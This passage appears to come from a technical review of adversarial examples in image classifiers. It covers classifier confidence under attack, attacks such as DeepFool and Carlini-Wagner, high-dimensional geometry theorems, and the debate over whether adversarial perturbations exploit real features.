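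When Hekler and colleagues switched to corrupted or unusually difficult pictures, confidence rose relative to accuracy in every network design, though ConvNeXt remained underconfident. They did not test adversarial examples. Calibration is an average over a test set, and an attacker does not draw pictures from that set at random. A network can therefore be well calibrated on photographs and still assign 99% confidence to the wrong class on a picture built to widen the gap between that class's score and the others. Adversarial training reduces overconfidence, according to *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), but it does so by changing how the network responds to such pictures.

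### Confidence far from the training data

Linear scores have no built-in limit, so a network made of linear pieces can become more confident as a picture moves away from its training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks. When all the values of almost any picture x are multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx moves along a straight ray. The network divides the input space into a finite number of linear pieces, and each piece is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The ray must therefore enter a last piece and stay there.

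Inside that piece, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gaps between the logit with the highest rate and the others therefore grow without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the piece. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature T cannot prevent this, because a large enough α offsets any T.

Real pictures have a fixed range of pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up pictures of random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for an ordinary MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 one, and most of the scaled pictures had pixel values outside the permitted range. After the researchers clipped those values back into range, at least 98.7% of the pictures still received more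 than 95% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues had done a simpler test in 2014. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to digit classifiers and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 50%. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. It labelled 45.3% of these errors "5" and none "8". Replacing softmax with separate sigmoids reduced the error rate to 68% and the average confidence to 87.9%, so softmax's requirement that outputs sum to one explained only part of the effect.

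The values in this noise came from a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread of 1, so about two thirds of them fell outside the range of a real MNIST pixel. Noise does not automatically produce a confident answer. On smoothed noise within the valid range, the MNIST network of Hein and colleagues averaged only 46% confidence, and in the panda figure GoogLeNet gave the speckle pattern no class above 8.2%. But when Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise picture for the point with the highest confidence, the average confidence was 100% on all four collections.

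The altered panda is very close to the original photograph, so distance alone cannot explain the classifier's 99.3% confidence that it shows a gibbon. For both the panda and the noise, the gap between class scores grows steadily as the input moves along a line. The noise involves a long move in almost any direction, while a short move is enough for the panda because the attacker has chosen the direction in which the gap grows fastest.

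Hein and colleagues also showed that different training can weaken this growth. They trained networks to give low confidence on noise pictures and on nearby points where the network was most confident, without using attacked photographs. Test error hardly changed. On adversarial examples, average confidence fell from 100% to 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and to 36.9% for SVHN, a collection of house numbers, but only to about 86% for CIFAR-100. A ReLU network can therefore be accurate on clean pictures without being almost certain of its wrong answers on attacked ones.

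### Networks that become less confident under attack

A radial basis function (RBF) network scores a picture by its distance from reference points. Each unit outputs exp(−γ‖x − c‖²), which equals 1 at the reference point c and shrinks towards zero as x moves away in any direction. Every logit is close to zero when x is far from all the reference points, and Hein and colleagues proved that softmax then gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K.

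Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network with the same step of 0.25 they had used on the other digit classifiers. The network got 55.4% of the digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits, so a system could have rejected the wrong answers by their low confidence. The network made no errors on the random noise.

Unlike GoogLeNet's, this network's scores fall with distance, and its outputs do not have to add up to one, since ten softmax values cannot all be below 10%. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues deliberately made both changes to ordinary networks by replacing the last layer with units that measure distance from learned points. As the attack grew stronger, the modified networks' accuracy levelled off well above that of the standard networks,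 and their confidence kept falling.

RBF units respond only near a particular point, so they cope badly with pictures that differ from it in harmless ways. Deep RBF networks are also hard to train. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) proposed new loss functions to avoid the vanishing gradients that had hindered their training. Linear units remained the usual choice, so the growing gap between class scores remained too.

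### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Some attacks aim for the smallest change that will alter the label, and their results are often near ties. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed one such attack, *DeepFool*, to measure how close a picture is to a boundary. It treats the nearby boundaries as flat, moves the picture to the nearest one, and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes (*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). In practice, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attacker then lengthens the perturbation slightly, for example by 2%, to make sure the picture crosses the boundary.

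On the path in the worked example, a perturbation 2% longer than the one that reaches the boundary would give "gibbon" 53% of the combined probability of "panda" and "gibbon". Aigrain and Detyniecki measured a similar average confidence of 54.0% on DeepFool's examples, compared with 94.8% on correctly classified pictures. Their sentence refers to CIFAR-10 for the attack and to MNIST for the comparison, so the two averages may come from different networks.

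Their detection tests avoid that problem. On MNIST, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly classified digits. It accepted none of DeepFool's examples, but 68.1% of FGSM's and 55.1% of BIM's. On CIFAR-10, a similar threshold accepted 50.8% of DeepFool's examples and 99.9% of BIM's. Near ties were therefore easier to catch, though they sometimes passed, and BIM's repeated sign steps often produced examples with higher confidence than genuine pictures.

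The Carlini–Wagner attack lets the attacker choose how confident the wrong answer should be. It tries to increase the target logit's lead over the next highest logit until the lead reaches a set value, κ (kappa). With κ = 0, a tie is enough. With κ = 5 and only two classes, the target gets 99.3%, the same confidence as "gibbon" in the panda example. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* tested values from 0 to 40, and at 40 the odds in favor of the target are more than 10¹⁷ to 1.

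Making the classifier more confident in the wrong class requires a larger perturbation. *TREND* (2020) found that DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 tended to produce low-confidence examples, and that raising κ to 30 increased both the Euclidean norm and the max norm. Attackers often accept the larger change because more confident examples are also more likely to fool other models.

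High confidence does not make the wrong label stable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slid a small mask across CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded the classifier's output at each position, using more than 1,800 test pictures and nine kinds of attack. Covering part of a clean picture usually changed the output little, but on adversarial examples the confidence swung widely and the label often changed. Part of this result is unsurprising because some of the attacks, including DeepFool, stop near the decision boundary. But the wrong label also depends on many small changes acting together, and the mask removes some of them.

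### How much of the confidence does the attacker choose?

In the worked path, the gap rises by 11.27 over a step of 0.007, or by 1,610 for each unit of ε. To give "gibbon" a share p of the pair, the attacker needs a step of

ε = (6.36 + ln(p/(1 − p))) / 1,610

The 6.36 is panda's initial lead over gibbon, and the logarithm is the extra gap beyond the boundary needed for a given confidence in gibbon. A step size ε of 0.0040 produces a tie, 0.0070 gives 99.3% confidence in gibbon, and 0.0097 gives 99.99%. The attacker chooses ε, while the network determines the lead and the rate of 1,610.

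Within this range, the attacker can get almost any confidence by choosing where to stop. Goodfellow and colleagues chose ε to match the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, not to reach a particular confidence. FGSM has no rule for stopping at the boundary, so the 99.3% reflects the size of the gap at the end of the step. A DeepFool-style attack along the same path would have stopped just past the boundary, with gibbon at a little over 50%.

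GoogLeNet needed only a small further change to become confident in the wrong class. On these assumptions, going from a tie to 99.3% took another 0.003 per pixel value, which is too small to see. With smaller weights or a higher temperature, confidence would have risen more slowly, and the attacker would have needed a larger step to reach the same confidence. With an RBF network, a larger step would eventually have reduced the confidence.

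## Why does a decision boundary lie so close to ordinary images?

Researchers who measured whole test sets found a decision boundary close to almost every image, so the panda was not unusual. Part of the reason may be geometric. With enough dimensions, even a classifier that makes very few mistakes can misclassify some point near almost every input. But the theorems that prove such closeness is unavoidable rely on assumptions that photographs do not seem to meet.

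### How far away is the nearest boundary?

If two classes tie where w·x + b = 0, the Euclidean distance from a picture x to that flat boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of the weights. The DeepFool attack uses this formula at each step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it on six networks and divided each distance by the Euclidean norm of the picture itself. They compared the averages with those from FGSM, using the smallest ε that made a network misclassify 90% of the pictures.

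| Network | Pictures | Test error | Distance found by DeepFool | Distance found by FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 11% | 39% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 2.3% | 12% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 3.0% | 13% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.19% | 4.7% |

For GoogLeNet, the average distance from a picture to the decision boundary was about one five-hundredth of the picture's norm. If pixel values are typically about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is a change of about 0.001 per value, or a quarter of an 8-bit step. FGSM needed a perturbation 25 times as large, partly because a single ε had to work for nearly all the pictures.

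DeepFool does not always find the nearest boundary point. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true distance. The real boundaries are therefore at least as close as the table shows.

A boundary could be close to an image in one unusual direction and far away in all the others. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two ResNet designs. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They also tried random mixtures of these directions.

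The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. On the ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only after the 50th direction. This contradicts an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. Fifty directions are a small fraction of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

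### One mistake in a hundred

A decision boundary can lie close to almost every input, even in a simple example with no neural network. Suppose the inputs of one class have 150,528 independent coordinates, each following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and a classifier with one flat boundary gets 1% of these inputs wrong.

Only the direction at right angles to the boundary affects the distance to it. Along any single direction, the points follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and 1% of them lie more than 2.33σ to one side of the centre. A boundary with 1% of the points beyond it is therefore 2.33σ from the centre. A point's distance from the centre depends on all 150,528 coordinates. Each adds σ² to the squared distance on average, so a typical point lies σ√150,528, or about 388σ, from the centre.

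Half of the points in the class are within 2.33σ of a point the classifier gets wrong, and almost 98% are within 4.33σ, although two random points in the class are typically about 549σ apart. An attacker who knows the right direction can move a point 2.33σ by changing each coordinate by about 0.006σ. A random shift of the same length would almost never move the point across the boundary.

Greater accuracy moves the boundary only a little farther out, to 4.75σ with one error in a million and 6σ with one in a billion. To move it out to 38.8σ, a tenth of a typical point's distance from the centre, the classifier would have to make only about one error in 10³²⁹. The boundary is so close relative to a typical point's distance because of the number of dimensions. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, a typical point is only 28σ from the centre, so a boundary at 2.33σ is at 8% of that distance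 instead of 0.6%.

A differently shaped boundary would not keep errors farther away. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to this problem. By this inequality, a region behind a flat boundary has the fewest points near it of all regions with the same probability. So for any classifier that gets 1% of these points wrong, at least half of all the points are within 2.33σ of an error.

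### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this kind of geometry on trained networks. They trained networks to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error.

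The researchers nevertheless found errors by following the gradient while keeping each point on its own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the researchers found no errors with the same search, although this does not prove that there were none.

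Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model on this problem. Let p be its accuracy on the inner sphere, at least 0.5 but below 1, and let n be the number of dimensions. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error on it is then at most

O(Φ⁻¹(p) / √n)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the curve below it, which is 2.33 for 99% accuracy. The O means "up to a constant factor". For a fixed error rate, the distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. This is the Gaussian example again, rescaled so that a typical point lies at distance 1 from the centre.

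In 500 dimensions, the formula without the constant gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the nearest errors were about as far away as the limit allowed, so on this problem a network can become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

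The limit does not apply to a network that makes no errors, which is also possible. The researchers built a "quadratic network" whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. It separates the two spheres perfectly if all 500 of its coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 did, and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 were outside the range. The network still made no errors on 20 million random points, because the wrong coefficients largely cancel out for a typical point. Its estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, but an attacker could still find the errors.

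### Theorems about any classifier

Both examples rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any region that contains at least half of the points. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a short proof for one case in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions are labelled by hemisphere, according to the sign of the first coordinate x₁. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so x₁² averages 1/n. By Markov's inequality, the chance that |x₁| is at least 1/n^(1/4) is at most 1/√n. With 150,528 dimensions, at least 99.7% of the points are within about 0.05 of the plane that separates the classes.

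Although this classifier is perfect, a small change can alter the label it gives to nearly every point. The change also alters the correct label, because the point moves to the other hemisphere. An altered panda image, however, still looks like a panda to people, so its correct label stays the same. A theorem about label changes therefore does not always describe adversarial examples in the usual sense.

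Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general result for pictures with n pixel values between 0 and 1, which are points in an n-dimensional cube. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest probability density of that class, on a scale where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1. For a random picture from the class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or gives another label to some picture within Euclidean distance ε, is at least

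1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the original proof to correct the 2π in the original statement's exponent to π. For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. A distance of 1 is very short compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 388 for a picture of the panda's size.

The theorem applies to any classifier that labels every point, regardless of its design or training. It does not cover classifiers that can answer "don't know", although an attacker could then try to force that answer. The theorem is also much less informative for the max norm, where the bound has the same form but ε cannot usefully exceed 1, the whole range from black to white. Shafahi and colleagues derived a tighter version for classes that fill only a small part of the cube.

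The density U matters most. The panda's perturbation had a Euclidean norm of about 2.7, and for ε = 2.7 the bound is above zero only if U is below roughly 2 × 10¹¹. That limit is very strict in 150,528 dimensions. A class spread evenly over a cube that covers 99.98% of each pixel value's range already has a density of about 10¹³. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about that class, but this does not mean the class is safe.

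Other results relax one assumption but add another. Bastounis and colleagues compare twelve such results. Six hold for any classifier but assume that the attacked inputs come from some random distribution. The other six restrict the classifier, for example to a linear one or to a network with random weights. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation, but consider the theory a plausible high-level explanation of why current classifiers are vulnerable.

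### Convolutional networks with random weights

Theorems about random networks need no assumption about how pictures are distributed, because the randomness is in the weights. Most of them cover fully connected networks, but GoogLeNet is convolutional. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that these examples exist at a smaller distance from the input and showed how to find them.

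Their theorem concerns a network that separates two classes by the sign of its output. For any fixed input whose values all lie between −1 and 1, if the network's weights are then drawn at random from normal distributions, one gradient step on the input of Euclidean length O(1) flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the step's length is at most of order ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the input's Euclidean norm and n is the number of values in the input.

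A decision boundary lies close to ordinary images because the terms in a weighted sum largely cancel when the weights are random. For a single random weight vector w and an image x with n pixel values, the score w·x is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n, so moving x a distance of ‖x‖/√n along w can reverse the score's sign.

For 150,528 inputs, 1/√n is 0.26%, near the 0.19% that DeepFool measured for GoogLeNet. The match may be a coincidence, since the theorem does not specify the constant factor. The proof also requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much their width can grow, and smooth units, and GoogLeNet's ReLUs are not smooth. Like the earlier theorems about random weights, this one does not cover trained networks.

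### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem assumes that no class is too densely packed, but classes of photographs probably are. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, whereas almost every point in the cube looks like noise. If all the pandas lie in a thin part of the cube, U, the maximum density of the class, can be so large that the bound falls below zero.

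Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how thin that part is, using the three picture sets from their resolution experiments at up to 96 × 96 pixels. For each class, they measured the volume of a box around all its pictures, its sides aligned with the directions in which the pictures varied most. A box in so many dimensions has no volume unless it contains enough pictures, so they flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered the originals to get at least 30,000 per class.

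With the volume written as exp(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values, the average λ for food rose from 0.82 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.27 at 96 × 96. A λ of 2.27 gives the volume a class would have if each pixel value could use only about a tenth of its range. The box is a rough measure, because the altered copies do not faithfully represent all possible pictures of food.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then rewrote the theorem with γ = ε²/n, the mean squared change per pixel value. A class inside such a box has a density of at least exp(λn) somewhere, so the guaranteed probability is at most

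1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

This bound approaches 1 in high dimensions only if πγ is larger than λ. In the study's attacks, γ was typically between 0.0001 and 0.000001, while λ was about 1 or more. These values put the bound far below zero, where it gives no information. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the networks in the same study became easier to fool as resolution rose.

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the objection that pictures might fill no volume. They suggested adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class some volume, and then attacking the noisy pictures. This makes U finite, but U can still be enormous when the noise is faint and there are 150,528 dimensions.

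Shafahi and colleagues also found some evidence that a class's density affects how easily a network is fooled. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 × 56 pixels, which gave them about as many values (3,136) as CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072). Networks for CIFAR-10 were still far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which lowers the density of their classes. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the choice of norm.

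### When a stable classifier can exist

People are the most obvious counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. They still see a panda in the altered image, so a classifier far more stable than GoogLeNet exists for such pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what properties the data must have for such a classifier to be possible.

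Their first theorem gives a necessary condition for a robust classifier. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a random picture, and everything within Euclidean distance ε of it, with probability at least 1 − δ. Then for at least one class, a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε) contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of that class's pictures, where C is the volume the classifier assigns to the class. A robust classifier for varied, balanced classes can therefore exist only if the data are tightly packed. The proof shrinks the class's region by ε on all sides, which removes nearly all its volume when there are many dimensions.

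The second theorem also requires the classes to be separated, because two tightly packed classes could occupy the same small set. Suppose each class has a set containing at least a fraction 1 − δ of its pictures, and at most a fraction γ of the class's pictures lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier withstands every change up to ε with probability at least 1 − δ − γ. This classifier assigns a class's label to every picture in that class's set or within ε of it.

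Pal and colleagues' result is consistent with Shafahi and colleagues' result. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, the first class is concentrated around a single point of a sphere, where its density is unlimited, and the second class covers the rest. Shafahi and colleagues' bound then places no limit on robustness, and a single flat boundary separates the classes robustly. The second theorem does not provide a method for finding a robust classifier.

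The box measurements suggest that picture classes meet the necessary condition. Nobody has shown that they meet the sufficient one, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check the separation of real picture classes. The 2023 survey *It Is All About Data* describes several attempts to estimate the best achievable robustness from how concentrated a dataset is. Human vision is still the better evidence for photographs, although it is imperfect and nobody can write it as a formula.

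### How much further away could the boundaries be?

Gilmer and colleagues compared the two distances on MNIST. An ordinary convolutional network got 0.7% of the digits wrong, and its nearest errors were 1.3 away on average. The researchers then constructed a flat boundary that cut off 1% of the digits along one of the directions in which digits vary most. The average distance to the cut-off region was 6.59, so the network's errors were about five times closer than an error rate of about 1% requires.

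In the Gaussian example, points vary equally in all directions, so every flat boundary with a 1% error rate is 2.33σ from the centre. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a boundary that crosses a direction of high variation can be further away at the same error rate. However, the constructed region is not the error set of any working classifier, so it does not show that a network could reach 6.59.

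Paiton and colleagues found that, in real networks, the training method affected the distance to the decision boundary much more than the network's design or test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. Accuracy and the number of dimensions alone therefore do not determine the distance.

The sphere experiments show that ordinary training can also bring errors closer. Gilmer and colleagues started their quadratic network with all 500 coefficients in the correct range, so it made no errors anywhere, then trained it as usual. The average loss on test points kept falling, but the worst loss on the spheres rose quickly. After 1,000 training steps, the network had adversarial examples.

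## Why do trained networks respond to such changes at all?

Training rewards a network only for labelling real pictures correctly, so its response to faint speckle needs an explanation. Networks with random weights also respond to small input changes, but that does not explain why the response remains after training on photographs. Some researchers think the speckle imitates faint patterns that distinguish the classes in real pictures. Others attribute the response to decision boundaries that run too close to the data in directions where real pictures hardly vary, or to networks storing more features than they have room for.

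### Faint patterns that predict the class

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label well. Training only reduces the loss, so a network can learn to use an invisible pattern as readily as ears and tails if the pattern works equally well. An attacker can then alter the invisible pattern without changing the ears and tail.

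They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over all pictures and ρ is some number above zero. The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each picture:

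E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero. A useful feature that fails this stricter test is called non-robust.

An invented example shows why training would pick up such a feature. Suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each picture, a and b. Measurement a averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Measurement b is a hundred times smaller, averaging 0.01 and −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Either one alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

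For bell-curve data of this kind, which Ilyas and colleagues also analyse, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. Its score is 4a + 400b, and the error rate falls from 2.3% to 0.23%. But a typical picture, with a = 1 and b = 0.01, scores 8, and lowering b by 0.02 brings the score to zero. A classifier that used only a would withstand a change fifty times as large.

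### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They picked a target class for each training picture, changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labeled it as that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

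They chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog, for example, was assigned the target "cat". They ran both on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
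| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule makes the test especially hard, because a network that learned "cat" from the visible content of dog pictures would label real dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it had learned something from the perturbations that also holds for clean photographs.

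Ilyas and colleagues took a network that had undergone adversarial training and, for each training picture, adjusted an unrelated picture until the network's last hidden layer gave the same values for both. The adjusted pictures mainly keep the features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way had good accuracy on clean pictures and some resistance to attack, which suggests that fragility depends partly on the training data.

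The perturbations may also have taught the new network in other ways. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that they contain weak traces of ordinary, visible features of the target class. He calculated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. Traces are a less likely explanation when the targets are fixed, because they compete with the full-strength visible features of the original class.

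*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* describes a network trained on unaltered photographs, all given wrong labels generated with an already trained network. The new network still worked on the original test set. The article treats this result and the earlier one as cases of model distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another. If the wrong labels pass on the old network's decision rule, the new network's accuracy is weaker evidence about patterns in the photographs themselves.

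### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Adversarial examples often fool several networks, which suggests that they are not bugs, meaning accidents of one network's training. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that separate programs written in haste are unlikely to contain the same bug. However, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find examples that do not fool other networks.

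He attacked a ResNet18, a fairly small standard image network, while using ten more networks trained on the same pictures as a check. Each step lowered the sum

L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

where L is the loss, f the network under attack and fᵢ the other ten. The attack therefore favoured changes that fooled f and left the others right. For comparison he used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time and the new attack 98.6%. Against a freshly trained network, the same pictures succeeded 52.1% of the time for PGD and only 0.8% for the new attack.

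Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on his new examples got 2.5% of the clean test pictures right, well below chance. It got 75.9% when he scored it against the shifted labels, so it had learned to give each class the shifted label. With PGD examples, the two figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which, he argues, the data have no fragile directions. The pictures are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, a little random noise and 10% wrong labels. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was enough to change its classification of almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training data. Fitting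 the wrong labels required its output to change steeply between very similar pictures.

In their reply, printed with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result. They said they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing the bugs would not eliminate those. They added that his examples support the link between features and transfer, since the attacks that fail on other networks are also the ones from which a new network learns nothing.

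Their argument about leakage was weaker. They argued that a network trained with fixed targets follows the perturbations more than the visible content, which small traces could not explain. Nakkiran's replication found this when he limited the Euclidean norm, by 33.2% to 27.3%, but not when he limited the max norm.

Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty, because for any robust feature one can construct a fragile one that gives the same values on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues had conceded that their definition allows such artificial combinations, but argued that a network trained on them could not have done well on clean pictures. The relabelling experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the formal definition does.

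### Do the patterns help with anything except labels?

A pattern that carries real information about a photograph should help a network that learns without labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* using three methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of one picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They prepared pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, trained networks on them by each method, and fitted a simple linear classifier to what the networks had learned.

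Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the training methods, including ordinary training with labels, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 in training with labels, but only 0.074 in contrastive learning and 0.141 in diffusion models. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

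The result narrows the sense in which the patterns are useful but does not refute the original claim. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness by agreement with the label, and a shortcut that predicts labels on clean photographs meets that definition.

Li and colleagues cast more doubt on the reverse experiment. They tested networks trained on robust features against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than the original test had used. In one case, with ordinary labels and changes of at most 4/255, accuracy dropped to 12.4%. Removing fragile patterns from the data is evidently not enough to make a network robust.

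### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin, who built the black-and-white pictures that a linear classifier separates safely, sought the cause in the position of the boundary. Real pictures fill only part of the space of possible pictures and hardly vary in some directions. A boundary can tilt far in such a direction and still separate the classes, because almost no real pictures lie between its old and new positions.

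In a two-dimensional example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. When the data do not vary at all in the second direction, a point's distance to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the tilt, so the same change in tilt brings the boundary 6.3 times closer. A test on real pictures would show almost no difference.

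Overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training set, can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-and-white pictures with pure noise, which no rule can label reliably. When they allowed a support vector machine some training errors, its boundary stayed within about 3 degrees of the ideal one. When they made it fit every training picture, the boundary turned by about 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled it were then barely visible and looked like fine noise, as the panda's did, even though the classifier was linear.

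They found the same pattern with handwritten 3s and 7s. As they relaxed the penalty that discourages overfitting, the classifier's tilt away from the line joining the average 3 and the average 7 grew from 4.8% to 92% of a right angle. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With a weaker penalty, the classifier tilted further along directions in which the digits vary little, which improved only its fit to the training digits.

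Tilting the boundary can also improve accuracy. In the example with measurements a and b, the best boundary leans heavily towards b, which cuts errors tenfold. Tanay and Griffin call adversarial examples "type 1" when the tilt improves accuracy and "type 2" when it does not. They suspected that the adversarial examples affecting deep networks are type 2.

The relabelling experiment counts against that guess. A tilt that fits accidents of one training run should not help a new network classify clean photographs. Tanay and Griffin also said they did not know how to prevent this kind of overfitting in deep networks. Even for linear classifiers, the penalty worked only when it applied directly to pixel values. After they rescaled the digits so that every direction varied equally, the classifier got 1.5% of the test digits wrong, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could alter its answer.

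*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training corrects the tilt more reliably. This would explain why attacks on robust networks stay closer to the region that real pictures occupy.

### Boundaries that cling to the data

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) develops a similar idea for the curved boundaries of deep networks. A manifold is a smooth surface, usually with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Networks that compress and restore pictures can typically do so using ten to a hundred times fewer numbers than the picture has pixel values, so Shamir and colleagues treat natural pictures as lying on or near such a surface.

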